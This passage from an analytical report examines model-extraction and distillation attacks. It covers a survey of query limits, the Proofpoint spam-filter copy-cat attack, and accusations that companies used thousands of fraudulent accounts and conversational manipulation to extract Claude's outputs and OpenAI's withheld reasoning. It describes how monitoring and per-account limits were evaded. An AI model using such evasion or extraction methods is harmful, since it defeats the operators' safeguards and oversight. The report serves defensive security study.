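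These campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation, which made them much easier to spot than they would be on a large service. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The monitor also raised false alarms in about 80% of weeks for groups of customer accounts that were only testing the chatbot on a standard set of maths questions. However, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the attacker's model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. Khilar studied text, so the figures may not apply to image classifiers.

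### Which budgets remain plausible

A budget of a few thousand queries is realistic against a service that sells predictions. The queries cost a few dollars, and an attacker can get around per-account monitoring with a few dozen accounts. Many services may not monitor queries at all. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that the commercial systems researchers had attacked with repeated queries did not appear to check those queries for inappropriate content. A service that keeps a store of past queries shared across accounts might still stop Jacobian-based augmentation.

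The cost of 200,000 queries is still trivial, but monitoring matters. The attack remains plausible if nobody monitors the queries or if the images look ordinary, as pictures from a diffusion model might. At two million queries, an attacker needs either an unmonitored service or about 20,000 accounts. Khilar cites a campaign against Anthropic that used about 24,000 accounts, so this is possible, but few people would do it to copy a classifier of house numbers.

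If a filter penalizes accounts for submitting forbidden content, even 800 queries may be too many for an attacker with one account. Such an attacker has good reason to train offline on whatever similar data they can find, and a labelled test set would be worth far more to them than the $10 it costs to label.

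## Practitioner survey and recorded attacks on deployed systems

An outsider can build a synthetic dataset only if they can query the target and see its answers. To find out how often deployed systems allow this, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, Slack communities and LinkedIn, and excluded people who worked only with a finished product such as ChatGPT. They offered no payment, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money. Just over half of the respondents had models in production, and 77% worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe.

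The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Respondents with several projects picked one, "for example your favorite". Respondents reported which parts of their project third parties could access and estimated how many answers an outsider could get from the model over its lifetime.

### What outsiders can access

| What third parties can access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
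| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Queries, outputs and training data | 2.6% |
| Queries, outputs and model parameters | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | About 3% |
| At least one question unanswered | 25.1% |

Of the 203 people who answered all the relevant questions, 44% let outsiders submit queries and see outputs but gave them no other access, and about a third gave them no access.

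Grosse and colleagues use "test data" to mean deployment inputs, so they count the ability to send queries as access to it. The survey therefore supports the assumption that many attackers can query their target, but it does not measure how many could obtain a developer's held-out test set. The questionnaire does not define "test data", so some respondents may have taken it to mean the held-out set.

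The 7.4% may describe the reverse situation, in which outsiders see outputs but cannot choose the inputs. The patterns that include queries add up to 46.4%, yet Grosse and colleagues report elsewhere that only 39.5% of respondents allowed queries, while 49.1% exposed outputs. These totals would fit if the paper's table had the two columns swapped. An attacker could not build a synthetic dataset under either reading, because that requires both choosing inputs and seeing the model's outputs for them.

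Respondents' answers about training data are the closest evidence on access to held-out test sets, since developers usually take both from the same collection. Only 6.6% made their training data public, and 71.6% gave no access to it. If developers guard their test sets as closely, few attackers could get one directly.

Some attackers could collect similar data themselves from public sources such as the internet. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from such sources, and 47% had used no public data. Respondents at companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, so matching data may be hardest to find for the best-established systems.

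### How many queries systems allow

The next table compares the respondents' query limits with the number of queries published attacks need. Grosse and colleagues took the paper counts from two earlier surveys. "Evasion" means fooling a deployed model with an altered input.

| Queries allowed over the model's lifetime | Respondents | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
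| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most respondents allowed very few queries or set no limit. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of respondents set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries and should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit.

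These answers give a rough idea of how many systems each kind of attacker could try to attack. The shares are ranges because respondents chose a bracket rather than giving an exact limit.

| Attack | Queries needed | Respondents whose limit allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained offline on a labelled test set | 1, to submit the adversarial example | At least 44.4% |
| Augmentation from 100 seeds | 800 | 24.1% to 28.9% |
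| Labelling 10,000 unlabelled test images | 10,000 | 16.7% to 24.1% |
| Diffusion images, against a Tiny-ImageNet classifier | 200,000 | 15.6% to 16.7% |
| Data-free extraction, against an SVHN classifier | 2,000,000 | 15.6% to 16.7% |

By this estimate, an attacker with a labelled test set could try 1.5 to 1.8 times as many systems as one who needs 800 queries. The difference could be larger, because the paper appears to count the questionnaire's lowest answer, "fewer than 10", as zero. Some systems with that answer might accept the single input that an offline attacker has to submit.

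Raising the number of queries an attack needs from 800 to two million rules out only another 7% to 13% of respondents' systems, because most of those that allow 800 queries have no limit at all. But a system without a fixed limit may still charge for queries or monitor them. Grosse and colleagues also point out that adding a limit is easy, so a security assessment should not depend on the current setting.

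### What the survey leaves out

Grosse and colleagues count a company's clients, as well as its employees, as insiders. An attacker can become a client by opening an account with a paid service, so the survey probably understates how many systems a determined attacker could query.

The survey also didn't record whether outsiders get hard labels or confidence scores. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask, but people who tested the questionnaire found the question too specific for a sample that included systems without classes. An attacker who can see outputs may therefore be in a much stronger or weaker position than the 32.8% suggests.

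The respondents' systems differed from the usual image benchmarks. More than half took inputs with only 10 to 1,000 features, and datasets on the scale of ImageNet were uncommon. Some attacks need fewer queries when there are fewer features. For example, an attacker can recover a linear classifier with 100 features in 101 queries if the classifier returns precise confidence scores. However, 38% of respondents relied on subject experts to work with their data, so an attacker might need similar expertise to invent plausible inputs. Grosse and colleagues add that developers of malware detectors keep secret how they convert a file into features.

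A random sample of 271 respondents would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but this sample was not random. The respondents were English-speaking volunteers, with a lean towards Europe, and each described one project. They could report only the forms of access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher.

### Whether attackers need substitutes at all

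A survey of access shows what attackers could do, but their actual attacks may be simpler. Grosse and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) for the point that attacks in practice have not needed the complexity of those in academic papers. They also use it to argue that threat models should include costs, since people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

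If a simpler trick works, such as rewording a fraudulent message until it gets through, an attacker has no reason to train a substitute and needs neither a test set nor a synthetic dataset. Comparisons of substitutes trained on different data would then overstate the threat from both kinds of attacker.

Grosse and colleagues interpret the title more narrowly. They argue that computing gradients requires both inputs and outputs, which outsiders often lack. They call for more research on attacks that succeed without knowing the target's data or seeing its outputs, including tests of transfer between datasets as well as between models.

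### A copied email filter

At least one substitute attack has worked on a commercial product in normal use. Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for spam and malicious mail, wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, an attacker could collect these scores, use them to build a "copy-cat" classifier, and then use the copy to write emails that scored better.

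The case comes from a 2019 talk at DerbyCon, a security conference. MITRE, a US research organisation, includes it in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored each word based on several variables and marked an email as spam if its total was too low. The researchers searched their copy offline for the words that influenced it most, according to PromptRiskDB's summary of the ATLAS entry. Words that scored well included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers then wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter and got past it.

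The attack followed the same steps as the laboratory attacks, but the researchers had no control over how Proofpoint trained its filter. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, had supplied the training data for the classifiers they attacked at MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

According to the vulnerability record, an attacker only had to collect the scores in the email headers. Anyone who receives mail through the filter can match those scores with the emails in their inbox, so an attacker does not need Proofpoint's test set. The inbox is a sample of the filter's real inputs, labelled by the filter itself, which makes it more useful for copying the filter than a test set with true labels.

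This attack was easier than many others because the filter revealed numerical scores, not just "spam" or "not spam", and because the researchers could change an email freely as long as its malicious part still worked. Someone altering an image usually has to keep the changes small. The vulnerability record doesn't give the number of emails involved, so the case isn't evidence about realistic query budgets.

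The practical damage is disputed. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says the copied component was a spam detector that customers commonly used with a second scoring service, so a good score from the detector would not guarantee delivery if the second service flagged the message. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10 (low) on one version of the standard scale and 4.3 (medium) on an older version. Researchers carried out the attack to demonstrate a weakness, so the case shows that the method could work on a real product, but not that criminals have used it.

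### Distillation campaigns against language models

The largest recorded attacks of this kind have targeted language models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model, Claude.

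| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The more than 16 million exchanges average nearly 700 per account, but some accounts were more active than others. Anthropic attributes hundreds of accounts to Moonshot, which would put that company's average at several thousand exchanges per account.

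Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reports that the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single prompt could look harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt, all targeting one narrow ability, tens of thousands of times.

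The attackers could also redirect their queries quickly. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A fixed collection of examples would not have included the new model's answers.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

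In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusations to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The US agencies allege that these companies and the three that Anthropic had accused extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

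### The attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning

Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the record a model produces while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users because it could help a competitor reproduce the model's abilities. The operators manipulated conversations with the model until it reproduced the reasoning in readable form, without breaking into any database.

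According to figures from OpenAI in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.

On those two days, users sent an average of only four suspicious prompts each. A monitor that examined one account at a time would have had very little evidence, and a lifetime limit of 100 queries per account would not have stopped the campaign.

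OpenAI describes the activity only as "consistent with adversarial distillation". The prompts show that somebody was trying to extract reasoning, but OpenAI does not claim to have traced the results to a finished model.

### What the distillers needed to have

The alleged campaigns resemble the synthetic-dataset attack on an image classifier. In both, the attackers write inputs, record the target's answers and train a model on them. In one part of the DeepSeek campaign, Claude graded answers against a set of criteria, much as an image classifier labels pictures. In other parts, the attackers used Claude's full responses as training examples or had it generate tasks for their model to practise on.

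Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says the attackers held data from the company's own test sets, and they had no obvious need for it. The attackers wanted to distill the target model's behaviour, which they could get only by querying it. A benchmark of coding problems, for example, has correct solutions but doesn't show how Claude reasons to reach them.

Image classifiers are harder to copy without realistic data than language models are, because text removes two of the main obstacles. A person or a language model can write any number of plausible questions, whereas an attacker with no images has to start from something like random noise. A language model's answers also contain far more information than a hard label. A response from Claude, for example, may run to several paragraphs and include an explanation.

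The accused companies already had capable language models, large collections of text and staff who could use them for training. In that respect they resemble attackers who start with a pretrained image network and therefore need far fewer queries. The campaigns are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the target's test data, but not that an attacker needs no data at all.

Almost all of this activity was also aimed at copying the model. The February account describes attempts to reproduce Claude's abilities, not to find inputs that Claude would misjudge. Proofpoint's filter is the only case recorded here that concerns fooling a classifier, and anyone who looked at the email headers could see its scores.

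### How strong the evidence is

Nearly all the figures come from the companies under attack, which compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues in the same account that distillation strengthens the case for them. The restrictions would look less effective if Chinese companies had caught up through their own engineering.

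Anthropic says it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses and payment methods, tracing some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matching the details of other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies in the industry saw the same activity in some cases. Outsiders cannot check these matches because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. OpenAI gave less support for its accusation. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence and declined to give more information "for security reasons".

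The government advisory lists the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the stated period and long after R1's first release in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions or later training in mind, but the dates as printed can't all be right. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. OpenAI had made that model's weights public, so using it would not have required a black-box attack.

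In July 2026, the US accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China's government rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers were also sceptical. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to technical innovations in Kimi K3. The September advisory later repeated the accusation and specifically alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's claim, but Johnson's article for the site includes no reply.

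The dispute is mostly about who ran the campaigns and how much those campaigns contributed to their models. Even if every attribution were wrong, the traffic would still show that someone could send millions of queries to a commercial model. The number of exchanges alone can't establish whether the resulting models were good copies.

### Withholding the most useful answers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, says the figure measures extracted reasoning tokens, so it doesn't cover Claude's other output.

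*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and raised the cost of repeated attempts. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Anthropic tested how much seeing a model's full reasoning helps an attacker distill the model. A model trained on complete reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Withholding the full record is similar to returning hard labels instead of confidence scores, because the attacker can still learn from the answers but learns less from each one.

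The student trained on summaries scored 89% as high as the other student, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning does not mean a 99% fall in what a distiller can achieve. The article gives no score for the student before distillation, so readers cannot tell how much of either result came from Claude. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have found methods it doesn't detect, the true reduction is smaller.

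Companies also lose revenue when they block distillers, who pay for their queries. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by refusing this traffic. A company that sells access to a classifier has the same incentive to ignore an attacker who pays for every query, which may help explain why an outsider can sometimes send so many.

### Attacks that leave little trace

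Companies are much more likely to notice attackers who send many queries, so the known cases are not a fair sample of all attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both found campaigns by looking for repeated patterns across many accounts. An attacker who trained a substitute model offline on a leaked test set would send only the finished adversarial example, and the operator might see only one wrong answer.

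Suppose that 20 attackers use queries and another 20 use leaked test data, and that operators detect half of the first group but only one attacker in the second. The record would then contain ten query-based attacks and one that used test data, although both kinds were equally common. So the small number of recorded attacks that use test data is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The survey's figures on closed training data are better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone detecting an attack.

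Attacks on ordinary classifiers may go unrecorded for a different reason. If a bank's cheque reader accepts a forged cheque, the bank may never find out whether the forger used a substitute model, and even if it does, it has little reason to publish the case. The Proofpoint attack became public because the researchers who carried it out presented it at a conference.
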